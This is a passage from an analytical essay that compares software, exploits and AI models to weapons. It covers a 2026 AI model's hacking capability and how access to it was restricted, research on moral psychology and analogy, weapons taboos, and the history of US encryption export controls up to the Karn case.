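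A product's intended purpose affects whether it belongs on a list of military goods and how much blame its maker deserves. How directly the product causes harm affects whether governments should control it or punish the people who misuse it. Governments ban nerve gas, for example, but they prosecute telephone fraudsters rather than ban telephones.

Non-proliferation can work only if the items are hard to copy, since counting and limiting them is pointless when anyone can easily make another. Licensing needs a point of control, such as a factory, a border post or a company's server, where somebody can check a buyer or refuse a request.

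The larger the share of defensive and civilian use, the stronger the case for something milder than a ban, because a ban takes the product away from hospitals and banks too. The scale of the worst outcome affects when a government should act. Punishment afterwards may be enough if the worst outcome is a burglary, but if it is the loss of a city, a government has good reason to act before anyone has done anything, even when the probability is low.

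| | Made to harm? | How harm follows | Cost of a copy | Point of control | Defensive and civilian use | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Usually | Directly | Price of a rifle | Maker, dealer, border | Hunting, sport, policing | A massacre |
| Enriched uranium | Depends on enrichment | Once built into a bomb | Very high | A few large plants | Power and research | A destroyed city |
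| Encryption program | No | Hides the plans of people who do harm | Almost nothing | The seller; nobody after publication | Nearly all | An attack that police couldn't foresee |
| Undisclosed exploit | To break in, or to prove that someone could | Through the target computer | Almost nothing | Its finder and any buyer, until a repair | Testing and repair | Failure of a widely used system |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Through the plant's machinery | Almost nothing | Nobody after release | None, apart from the sabotage itself | A wrecked plant |
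| Open-weight AI model | Usually not | Through what users do with it | Almost nothing | The developer, before release only | Nearly all | Disputed; rises with ability |
| Same model as a service | Usually not | Through what users do with it | Users get no copy | The provider, at every request | Nearly all | The same, especially if someone steals the weights |
| AI chip | No | Through the models that people train or run on it | Price of a chip | A few makers, sellers, border | Nearly all | That of the worst such model |

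How well something fits the word "weapon" is a poor guide to how well weapons rules would work on it. Stuxnet fits the word better than any other code in the table, but an export licence could not have stopped it, because a state wouldn't apply for a licence to sabotage another state and nobody could recall the worm once it had spread. An AI chip isn't a weapon by any of the definitions above, but it is expensive to make and few parties handle it. Licensing depends on those two features, and in both of them the chip is closer to uranium than to software.

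An open-weight model and a service may use the same file, but a rule that depends on refusing requests has to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

An undisclosed exploit, unlike a rifle, stops being a danger to anyone who installs a repair from the maker of the flawed software. A rule that requires people to report flaws may therefore achieve more than one that stops exploits at the border, but policymakers would be unlikely to think of it by comparing exploits to rifles.

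### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company shared it with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other partners, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before less careful people got access to similar models.

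Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's hacking ability was an unintended result of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at repairing flaws. An earlier Anthropic model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

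Judged by its design, then, the model isn't a weapon. Under Rid and McBurney's definition and the Tallinn test, it would become one when somebody used it to attack, but its first users were defending their own software. Only a test based on capability explains why Anthropic held it back, and a skilled security engineer would also count as a weapon under that test.

Some outsiders doubted that the model was much of an advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports testing it on a simulated attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the test couldn't show how it would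 do against a well-defended system.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates building exploits from finding flaws. To measure exploit-building, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them focused on that skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

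The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so much of the rise could have come from spending more on the search. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, had reportedly already run several AI tools over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. It also thought that if such abilities became widely available, everyone would have to repair software much faster.

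The evidence is therefore strongest for the skill an attacker needs most, although a working exploit also helps a defender confirm that a flaw is real. Finding flaws protects people only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic reported on May 22 that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Of the 530 it had reported to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, 75 had been fixed.

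These results weaken part of Rid's argument from 2012. He argued that destructive code had to be custom-made and that few people could make it. Mythos Preview makes some of that custom work much easier. An attacker who wanted to wreck a particular plant would still need to know how its machinery worked, and perhaps have a copy to practise on.

Anthropic could restrict the model because it kept the weights and ran the model as a service. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic says a weaker model answers when Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking. By October the company had a programme with three levels of access for security professionals who could show they qualified.

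These arrangements resemble the sale of industrial explosives more than arms control. Dealers supply explosives to quarries and demolition firms after checking who they are. The comparison reflects the danger and the need for checks without implying that the customers are arms dealers. It becomes less accurate over time, because other AI companies can build similar models even if one restricts access, whereas a dealer's refusal to sell explosives doesn't help a stranger make them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, ordinary progress would have brought models to the same level of exploit-building about seven months later. Anthropic's restriction could give defenders a head start of roughly that length, which is a more modest aim than keeping the ability from spreading.

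### Whether technology is morally neutral

Many engineers and gun owners hold that technology is morally neutral and that only the person using it can do right or wrong. Lin's distinction between a weapon's effects and the purpose of its use supports part of this view. A gun does the same thing to a body whether a police officer or a robber fires it. A program that disables encryption might help police read a criminal's computer or help a terrorist read a government's. Countries don't agree on which uses of such programs are harmful, since each tends to see its own spying as beneficial and other countries' spying as a threat.

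The neutral view is right that blame belongs to people, not files. But those people include designers, who make some uses easier than others. Someone who shapes a club for hitting people has done more than supply a piece of wood. Stuxnet's makers fitted it to the machinery of one kind of plant, and it was useful only for sabotage. They could still argue that the sabotage was right because it delayed an Iranian bomb, but they would then be defending what they built it to do, and the claim that code is neutral wouldn't strengthen their case.

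For a general model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not train specifically to hack, what the developer knew matters more than what it designed the model to do. Before testing, Anthropic could have said that it was building a better programmer. After testing, it knew that the model could also help a novice break into computers, so deciding who could use it became a choice with foreseeable victims. Anthropic could also still make some uses harder, for example by having a weaker model answer certain requests. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't count on such limits, because users can remove them. Publication isn't necessarily wrong, since many people may benefit from a model they can alter and run themselves, but the developer has to weigh those benefits against misuse before releasing the weights, because there will be little chance to do so afterwards.

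## How a comparison makes a technology a moral issue

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should weigh the benefits against the misuse, on the assumption that enough benefit could justify some misuse. People don't reason about everything this way. Hardly anyone would ask how many jobs a slave trader provides before deciding whether he should stop. Comparing software to weapons may lead people to think about software the way they think about the slave trade. Psychologists have studied how such changes happen, mostly in people's views of smoking and eating meat.

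### From preference to value

In *The Process of Moralization* (1999), the psychologist Paul Rozin called this change moralisation and described it as the conversion of preferences into values, either in one person's life or across a culture. He and two colleagues had already argued, in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997), that Americans had moralised smoking in recent decades. Someone who refuses steak because she thinks killing cattle is wrong has a reason to mind what her neighbours eat, while someone who refuses it because of her cholesterol does not.

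Rozin thought the change mattered because governments tend to pay more attention to things that people moralise, parents tend to pass the attitude on to their children more reliably, and people tend to feel entitled to censure those who disagree. They also look for more reasons to support the view they already hold. Someone who comes to condemn an encryption program may then collect arguments against it, so refuting one of them might not change her mind.

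*The what, how, and why of moralization* (Rhee, Schein and Bastian, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of moralisation. A person may see a moral question where she saw none before, or she may come to see something as very wrong that she had thought only slightly wrong. Skitka (2021) calls the first moral recognition and the second moral amplification. An office manager who hears that her encryption program is a munition might experience recognition, since she probably thought of it until then as an ordinary office tool. A human rights lawyer who hears that spyware is a weapon is more likely to experience amplification.

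People can moralise something new by attaching it to something they already condemn, which psychologists call moral piggybacking. Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, showed people emotive material about the ethics of eating meat and followed their attitudes over time. In their model, piggybacking is one of the forces that push a person to moralise, and her attitude settles where these forces balance those that pull her away from moralising.

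A Romanian bill on vaping looks a little like the old American classification of encryption. In 2018, a group of politicians and the health ministry proposed to classify vaping as a form of smoking, although e-cigarettes produce vapour and no smoke. Senior health officials said, without good evidence, that vaping was more dangerous than smoking. *A Person-Centered Approach to Moralization* (Arhiri, Gherman and Holman, 2022) surveyed 348 Romanians who didn't vape in the months before the bill lost its final vote. The more strongly people moralised cigarettes, the more strongly they moralised e-cigarettes, even when the researchers controlled for disgust and for beliefs about harm to children. People with a low opinion of vapers also moralised vaping more, so the researchers suggested that some people use morality to justify disliking a group.

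The survey measured everything at once, in a sample recruited partly by word of mouth, so it can't show that the feelings about cigarettes came first. But it raises the possibility that people who already dislike hackers or AI companies welcome a comparison with arms dealers for reasons that have little to do with code.

### The marks of a moralised attitude

A moralised attitude differs from a strong preference. Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* that a moralised attitude feels objectively true, arouses outrage and a wish to punish, and resists change. People who strongly prefer tea don't usually think that coffee drinkers are wrong or should be punished.

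It also resists trade-offs. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures this kind of resistance by asking people whether they agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. These questions are meant to separate objections of principle from objections that depend on results, such as the number of civilians killed. If autonomous weapons became more accurate than soldiers, someone who opposes them because they pick the wrong targets ought to reconsider, but someone who opposes them on principle would have no reason to.

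Perceived harm to others seems to be a powerful cause of moralisation. Pratt and colleagues gave 196 Americans one of four stories about Jordan, who goes to a crowded town festival while ill. Jordan was either extremely contagious or unable to infect anybody, and either looked healthy or had oozing boils. Contagion made people much more likely to treat the outing as a moral issue, and accounted for about a third of the variation in their answers. The boils had no detectable effect. In another experiment, participants first judged a decision to start or stop taking sleeping pills, then read that such decisions caused or prevented 2,000 road deaths a year. Harm to others again led people to moralise the behaviour.

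Other psychologists are less convinced. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, in *Attitude Moralization*, used two experiments and a field study to argue that moralisation probably isn't intuitive or rooted in perceived harm. Pratt and colleagues note that some earlier research paired a behaviour with unrelated harm, such as a picture of a cut finger, while theirs described harm that the behaviour itself caused. That may explain some of the disagreement, and it is also a reason to be cautious about applying results on illness and sleeping pills to export policy.

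If harm does matter, weapons comparisons are harder to study, because the word "weapon" brings victims to mind. A listener may condemn a program because the comparison has led her to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it gets people killed. Or the likeness itself may have led her to extend her condemnation of weapons to the program. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that varies the likeness.

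### The Edinburgh experiments

Psychologists at the University of Edinburgh have tried this. Pedersen, Moore and colleagues (2026) presented the idea in *Moralisation By Analogy* at a conference in Barcelona. Their preprint, *Moralization by Analogy*, reports two studies, with 292 and 234 participants.

Participants read about an immoral act before judging acts that are normally morally neutral. In the analogy condition, the immoral act was similar in structure to the neutral act, while in the control condition it was unrelated. As an invented example, the neutral act might be reading a stranger's newspaper over his shoulder on a train. Opening a stranger's post would be an analogous immoral act, and kicking a dog would be an unrelated one. Both groups had just read about something bad, so a general mood of disapproval can't explain a difference in their judgments.

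Participants judged the neutral acts more harshly after an analogous immoral act than after an unrelated one, but only if they found the two acts comparable and thought the immoral act was highly immoral. Each of these judgements strengthened the effect of the other. When people thought the analogy was poor, they moralised the neutral act less than the control group did.

This fits Gentner's view that analogies carry over relations, since people transferred the condemnation only when they could match the relations in the two cases. It also fits earlier work on moral dilemmas. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) used six experiments to test a theory of how judging one dilemma affects the judgement of a similar one. In that theory, whether a judgement transfers, and in which direction, depends on how people represent cause and effect in the two dilemmas.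 The Edinburgh studies start from normally neutral acts, which is closer to the case of a new technology.

The researchers controlled which immoral act each participant read about, but not whether the participant found the two acts comparable. Someone who already felt uneasy about reading over a stranger's shoulder might have been quicker to accept the comparison with opening his post. The preprint's evidence that analogies can moralise an act is therefore stronger than its evidence about why they work on some people and fail on others. It is also unclear why the backfire occurred. People who notice a bad argument against something may suspect that there are no good ones, or they may resent the attempt to persuade them.

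A changed judgement also has to last to affect policy. *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health* (Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik, 2022) cites work by Scott Clifford on persuasive messages that provoke anger and disgust, in which the effect of seeing one message lasted at least two weeks. That is long enough to matter in a vote, though Clifford studied emotional language, not analogies as such.

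### Why comparisons with weapons should divide people

Applying the Edinburgh results to software is an inference. If they do apply, comparing software to weapons should divide an audience more than persuade it, because listeners disagree about whether software resembles a weapon and about whether weapons are wrong.

Suppose a speaker says that selling exploits is like selling arms. A pacifist who finds the comparison convincing should think worse of the sellers. An army officer may find it just as convincing, but he considers weapons the tools of an honourable profession, so it gives him little reason to condemn the sellers and he may want to buy exploits himself. A security researcher who hates the arms trade may think the comparison ignorant, because she uses exploits to test hospital networks. If the comparison backfires with her, she will defend the exploit trade more warmly than if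 the speaker had said nothing. A poll taken before and after the speech might show no change in average opinion, even though the pacifist and the researcher had moved further apart.

The choice of weapon should matter too. Most people think a nuclear attack is worse than a shooting, so comparing software to a nuclear bomb could provoke stronger condemnation than comparing it to a rifle. But nuclear bombs are also more obviously unlike most software than rifles are, and an unconvincing comparison may backfire. Encryption is more like a helmet than a rifle, but comparing it to a helmet wouldn't help someone trying to stir up moral feeling, because there is nothing wrong with helmets.

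In the experiments, the effect of a comparison depends on whether people see the two things as comparable, and knowledge affects that. A listener who knows little about encryption may not notice that its uses are mostly civilian, so comparing it to weapons could moralise the issue most among the people least able to check the comparison. Knowledge can also make a comparison more convincing. An engineer who has watched an AI model write a working exploit overnight may take a comparison between AI and weapons more seriously than her neighbours do.

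A listener's background can also affect how they understand a comparison. In *Analogy and Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues (2009) examined how people draw on their culture's stories to understand new moral situations. Somebody who grew up with the story of Hiroshima may think of burned civilians when they hear "nuclear weapon". Somebody who learned at school that the bomb prevented a third world war may think of safety. They could hear the same sentence from Ratcliffe and compare AI to quite different things.

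To test directly whether a comparison makes a technology a moral issue, researchers would give everyone the same description of an AI model and its dangers. Some people would also read a comparison with a nuclear weapon, others a comparison with a power station, and others no comparison. The researchers would then ask whether the model should need a licence and, separately, whether its makers were doing wrong, since someone could easily believe the first without believing the second. If the groups were told about different dangers, the researchers could mistake a response to new information for a response to the analogy.

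Researchers would need a separate experiment to test the phrase "arms race", because it compares the rivalry between countries with an earlier rivalry and implies little about whether the software itself resembles a bomb. Some listeners may conclude that the rivals should agree to stop, and others that their own country has to build faster. Someone in the second group might also moralise the issue, by coming to see a pause as a moral failing on the part of the people who want controls.

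### How far people already moralise AI

Some people who hear AI compared to a weapon already see AI as a moral issue. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured how many people hold this view and how firmly in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest version reports four studies.

The first study looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post that includes a summary of the research. Headlines moralised AI slightly more than vaccines or genetically modified organisms. The sharpest rise in moral language about AI came within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. However, headlines are evidence of how journalists write, and their readers may moralise AI less.

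The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed signs of a moral objection. They said they would still be opposed if the use proved beneficial, that the amount of it made no difference, and that it was wrong everywhere. In an earlier version of the research, most opponents disregarded the possible risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered (AI art, AI companions and legal AI).

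Some of these answers may reflect disbelief. A woman who says she would oppose AI companions even if they turned out to be good for people may be unable to imagine that they could be, and she might change her mind if she saw it happen. The surveys show only how people expect to react to such evidence, which may differ from how they would react.

The researchers also found that people who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others, a pattern best explained by a single underlying factor. Yet these people typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. If they objected to each use for its own practical reasons, someone might oppose legal AI because it gets the law wrong but accept AI art. The researchers conclude that a general moral feeling about AI lies behind the particular complaints, and in the earlier version they add that the feeling comes first and the reasons later.

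The single factor is weaker evidence for that order of events than it may seem, because a general distrust of the companies that make AI would also lead someone to oppose several uses at once, and that distrust might come from reading about what the companies had done. A moral objection also doesn't make a practical one false. A person can think AI art is wrong in itself and also be right that it takes work away from illustrators.

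In the last study, the researchers went back to earlier participants, after 75 days for some and 573 days for others, and gave them a task in which using AI could benefit them. People who had moralised AI more were less willing to use it. An earlier score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, went with 42% less AI use. The survey answers therefore predicted behaviour more than a year and a half later. The moral views may not have caused that behaviour, since people with little practice using AI could have both disliked and avoided it.

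None of the four studies tested a comparison with weapons, so they can't show whether warnings about digital nuclear weapons made anyone moralise AI. The timing of the rise in headlines suggests that ChatGPT caused it, and most people used ChatGPT for tasks like writing emails. For the minority who already moralise AI, the results suggest that a weapons comparison could only strengthen an existing view. If attitudes to different uses of AI do share one source, a comparison that led people to moralise a model for its hacking ability might also make them think worse of an image generator that nobody had compared to a weapon.

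Whether people are right to moralise AI is a separate question, which Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) addresses in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* She accepts that condemning AI regardless of its consequences could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how moralisation works.

### When moralisation is a mistake

Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik call unjustified moralisation "mismoralisation". They test for it by checking whether the moral concepts and arguments are sound and whether people have the facts right. People can go wrong on the facts by knowing too few of them, appealing to irrelevant ones, or misunderstanding what causes what. The test depends on whether people ought to regard the issue as morally neutral, not on whether they used to.

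Their clearest example is tuberculosis. Before 1880, doctors thought the disease was hereditary. Once they learned that it was contagious, health campaigners began to talk of salvation and crusades. They blamed women for not keeping their homes clean enough, and they blamed the poor, whose living conditions made infection hard to avoid. The campaigners' mistake was to condemn people for having the disease. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik still agree that people have a duty to take reasonable care not to infect others, and that it may be right to condemn someone who infects others on purpose.

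The same distinction is useful for software. Most people who use encryption do nothing wrong, so condemning encryption itself is like condemning infection itself. Condemning a man who sells an exploit to a gang he knows will use it to rob pensioners is like condemning deliberate infection. He knows what he is doing and has control over it, which are the two conditions Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik set for moral responsibility.

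People easily make all three kinds of factual mistake about code. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people judged the model before anyone outside had measured how far ahead it was. People can also rely on irrelevant facts, such as a program's place on the Munitions List. That list included camouflage paint, so being on it is little evidence that a programmer has behaved badly. Mistakes about causes are probably the most common. Someone who blames a published encryption program for a terrorist attack assumes that the police would otherwise have read the messages in time, but the attackers might have used another program or met in person.

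Publishing the weights of a capable AI model is a harder case. The developer controls whether to publish, and she may have learned from testing what a stranger could do with the model. So neither condition clearly excuses her, even though she can't know who will misuse the model and can't stop them afterwards. She is more like someone who goes to the festival knowing she is contagious than someone who catches a cold. Whether she acts wrongly still depends on how likely serious misuse is and what good the model does, and people who agree about everything else can disagree about that.

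This is a general weakness of the test, which works well when the facts are settled, as they now are for tuberculosis, but less well while they are still disputed. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik also argued in 2022 that people were wrong to moralise Covid vaccination, partly because vaccinated people could still catch and spread the virus. They accepted that vaccination might somewhat lower the chance of infecting others. A reader who thought the reduction was large could apply the same test and reach the opposite verdict. AI capabilities change within months, so a verdict about AI may not stay correct for long.

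The test also applies to people who defend software. A campaigner who regards every restriction on publishing code as tyranny has moralised the issue as thoroughly as an official who regards every cryptographer as an arms dealer. The campaigner also needs a sound argument and needs to know whether the code in question protects private messages or wrecks power stations.

When moralisation is mistaken, Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik recommend that governments and others avoid language that provokes anger and disgust, and labels that lump different people together. They note that "anti-vaxxer" came to cover scientists who supported vaccination but had specific concerns, and they worry that such labels make researchers reluctant to publish. The label "arms dealer" could do the same to a security researcher who publishes an exploit to get the flaw fixed. Stigma can also provoke defiance, leading people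 to do the opposite of what was intended. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik think new technologies are especially prone to mismoralisation, and they advise people to withhold condemnation until they understand the situation better.

### The case for a taboo

Declining to moralise a technology can also do harm, and the history of weapons is the best argument for moralising some technologies. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and a convention that took effect in 1997 banned making or possessing them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Scholars of international relations often describe these restraints as taboos, meaning that leaders come to see certain weapons as things decent countries don't use, whatever the advantage.

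People disagree about how much of the restraint comes from moral feeling. Fear of retaliation explains much of it, but it explains less about the wars that nuclear-armed countries have fought, and sometimes lost, against opponents without nuclear weapons, although those opponents often had powerful allies. Taboos can also fail. Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used sarin in 2013. Still, governments accused of using gas usually deny it, which they seldom do when accused of firing artillery.

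A taboo works partly because people who hold it refuse to make trade-offs, which is also what makes moralised attitudes look unreasonable in surveys about AI. A general who is willing to use gas whenever the advantages outweigh the harm will eventually find a battle where they seem to, and his enemy will then use gas too. If he regards gas as out of the question, he won't weigh the advantages against the harm at all. Insisting that people stay open to new evidence about every use of every technology would remove this protection. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik accept that moralisation can hold bad actors to account and increase cooperation.

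But the taboos against chemical and nuclear weapons cover less than a loose comparison with weapons would. The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies toxic chemicals largely by purpose, so a waterworks may keep chlorine that an army may not put in a shell. The nuclear taboo is against using the bomb, and most of the countries that have one openly acknowledge it. Neither taboo extends to chemistry or physics in general. Disapproval is harder to defend when it spreads from a weapon to related civilian technology. Some supporters of nuclear power, for example, think the memory of the bomb has made people more afraid of reactors than the safety record warrants.

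By this standard, the best candidates for a taboo in software are particular acts that many people already reject on principle, such as attacking a hospital's computers or letting a machine decide to kill without human control. Writing an encryption program is a poor candidate. People who worry more about AI than encryption can object that if a lone attacker could use a model to cause a disaster, a taboo on use comes too late, because the attacker will ignore it. That is a reason to condemn releasing the model as well, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids stockpiling gas as well as using it. This argument depends on evidence that the model could cause such a disaster. It also has to account for the thousands of other uses an AI model has, since a stockpile of nerve gas is useful only as a weapon.

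### Wrongs and emergencies

Comparing a technology to weapons can also lead to what political scientists call securitisation, an idea from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars of international security. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate emergency measures that normal politics wouldn't allow, such as secrecy or rule by decree.

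Moralisation and securitisation can happen separately. Many Americans moralised smoking without anybody treating it as an emergency. A government might treat an approaching asteroid as an emergency without blaming anyone for it. Ratcliffe's speech leaned towards securitisation. He compared advanced AI models to nuclear weapons and said that the CIA had to move fast, which suggests that he didn't consider the models wicked. Amodei's comparison of chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea did both, because it described a danger and implied that the sellers were to blame.

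Moralising a product and securitising it also affect policy differently. People who moralise a product want to stop or punish whoever makes it, and may refuse a compromise that would reduce the harm. If they see it as an emergency instead, they may accept almost any compromise, including giving the product to their own intelligence agencies, as long as someone acts quickly and the enemy doesn't get it. A government that securitises AI may therefore build more of it.

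A claim that a technology is dangerous and a claim that someone acted wrongly need different answers. The State Department objected to exporting Karn's disk on national security grounds, and that objection could be sound even if Karn had done nothing wrong. Showing that he was an honest engineer with a textbook example would not have answered it. The useful questions were whether foreigners could already get the same code, and whether the danger was serious enough to justify a law that kept the decision out of the courts.

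## Encryption as a munition, 1976–2000

The State Department officials who turned down Karn's disk were applying a rule from a time when hardly anyone outside government used serious encryption. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had a near monopoly on the field. According to *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*, an appendix to a 1996 National Research Council report, the commercial market was small, and the best techniques were secret and used mostly by soldiers, diplomats and spies. Almost nobody else wanted ciphers, so treating them as military equipment caused few problems.

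### The case for control

In 1942 American codebreakers read enough of the Japanese navy's messages to learn that it planned to attack Midway, and American carriers were waiting when it did. British codebreakers, building on Polish work, read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine and used them to steer convoys away from submarines. Both successes depended on the enemy using breakable ciphers and never learning that they had been broken. A government with that experience had an obvious reason to stop its own companies from selling strong ciphers abroad.

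William Lowell, who ran the State Department office that licensed arms exports, made the modern version of the argument in a written statement that the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). As encryption products spread, he argued, foreign targets would find it easier to deny the United States information "vital to national security interests". Foreign forces had used encryption on battlefields, ships and submarines, and terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too. The harm he had in mind was a missed warning, which an intelligence agency may never discover.

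Critics answered that foreigners could buy equally good products elsewhere. Officials disagreed, but thought they couldn't give examples in public. In a 1996 executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, President Clinton wrote that disclosing the facts about foreign availability, or letting a judge review them, would touch on classified information. To show that a popular foreign cipher was no substitute for an American one, the NSA might have had to admit that it could read the foreign one, and its users would then have switched. The concern had a basis in fact. Journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA had for decades secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Anyone counting foreign suppliers in 1990 would have listed it as a source of strong encryption.

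An export control could work without stopping every copy, since most foreigners would keep using whatever encryption came with their office software. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) point out in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that they could even send encrypted messages abroad, because the rules covered only the encryption tools.

Outsiders had to take the main premise on trust. If officials can't reveal their evidence, the public can't tell whether they are protecting the country or just a monopoly.

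### Banks, strangers and professors

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for federal agencies, proposed a cipher for government offices and private companies. It came from an IBM design with a 128-bit key, but the version that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 had a key of only 56 bits. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. Someone who tried a billion keys a second would need at most 18 minutes to find a 40-bit key, a little over two years for a 56-bit key, and about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. Much of the later argument was about how long a key exported products should be allowed to use.

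Many people suspected the NSA of weakening DES so it could read other people's messages. The shorter key certainly weakened the cipher, but the National Research Council notes that other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened it against an attack few outsiders knew about. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. The government was therefore recommending DES to American banks while generally requiring American companies to get an arms licence to sell it abroad.

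A discovery in 1976 widened the demand much further. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, as armies did by handing out codebooks before a campaign. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this. Each person has two linked keys, a public one that anybody can use to scramble a message to her and a private one that she needs to unscramble it. A customer can therefore send his card number safely to a shop he has never dealt with. The online shops of the 1990s could hardly have operated without this.

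*Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), a historian's account, reports that Hellman later described the NSA's reaction to the new academic research as "apoplectic". An NSA employee, acting unofficially, warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group could break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, though the order didn't last.

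Officials who dealt with nuclear weapons had much greater powers. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private scientist creates it. In 1979 the government used that law to obtain a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. The court lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information.

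No such law covered ciphers. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, acknowledged in a speech that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but said "my concern is that the government has too little". Foley writes that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms export rules to publications was unconstitutional.

A study group of academics, officials and businesspeople then agreed, with one member dissenting, on a milder arrangement. From 1980, researchers could voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publication. They had submitted 25 by 1982, and the NSA asked for few changes over the following years. Officials had in effect stopped treating ideas about encryption as munitions, but they still treated devices and programs that way. This distinction became much harder to draw as encryption moved from heavy machines to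 programs, which a researcher could print as a page of text in an article.

### PGP and the book that could travel

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for ordinary people to encrypt their email. According to Kehl and colleagues, people uploaded it only to sites in the United States, but foreign users soon had copies. Zimmermann told Congress that trying to stop the spread of encryption was like trying to "legislate the tides and the weather". The Justice Department investigated him for three years for possible export violations, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. If putting a file on a domestic site counts as exporting it, its author needs a licence to publish it at all, which is a much broader restriction than the rule for shipping rifles.

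Karn tested the rules more deliberately. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that includes source code for several ciphers. Officials answered within three weeks that the book was outside their jurisdiction. A week later he asked about a disk containing the same code, and they classified it as a defense article. He lost two appeals within the department and then sued.

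Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Karn's claims in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification, and that whether the technology endangered national security was a "political question" for the President and Congress. For the free speech claim, he used a test that the Supreme Court had applied to David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in protest. The test lets the government restrict acts that are only partly speech if it has an important reason other than suppressing the message and restricts speech no more than necessary. Richey found that officials objected to the disk because it would help foreign targets encode their messages, not because of what the code expressed.

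Karn replied that the ciphers were already available abroad, or so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey would not examine this argument because, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, he considered it a foreign policy dispute and "not one into which this Court can or will delve". Karn therefore lost without any judge deciding whether keeping his disk in the country would do any good.

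There was a reason for the distinction between book and disk, even if it seems absurd. Somebody who had only the book had to type or scan the code and correct the mistakes before a computer could use it. How much that mattered depended on how much work it took. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP source code, which had left the United States legally as books, and rebuilt the program. American officials had foreseen the problem and reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. When Karn's case later returned to the district court, the judge ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone who wanted a working encryption system.

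### The move to the Commerce Department

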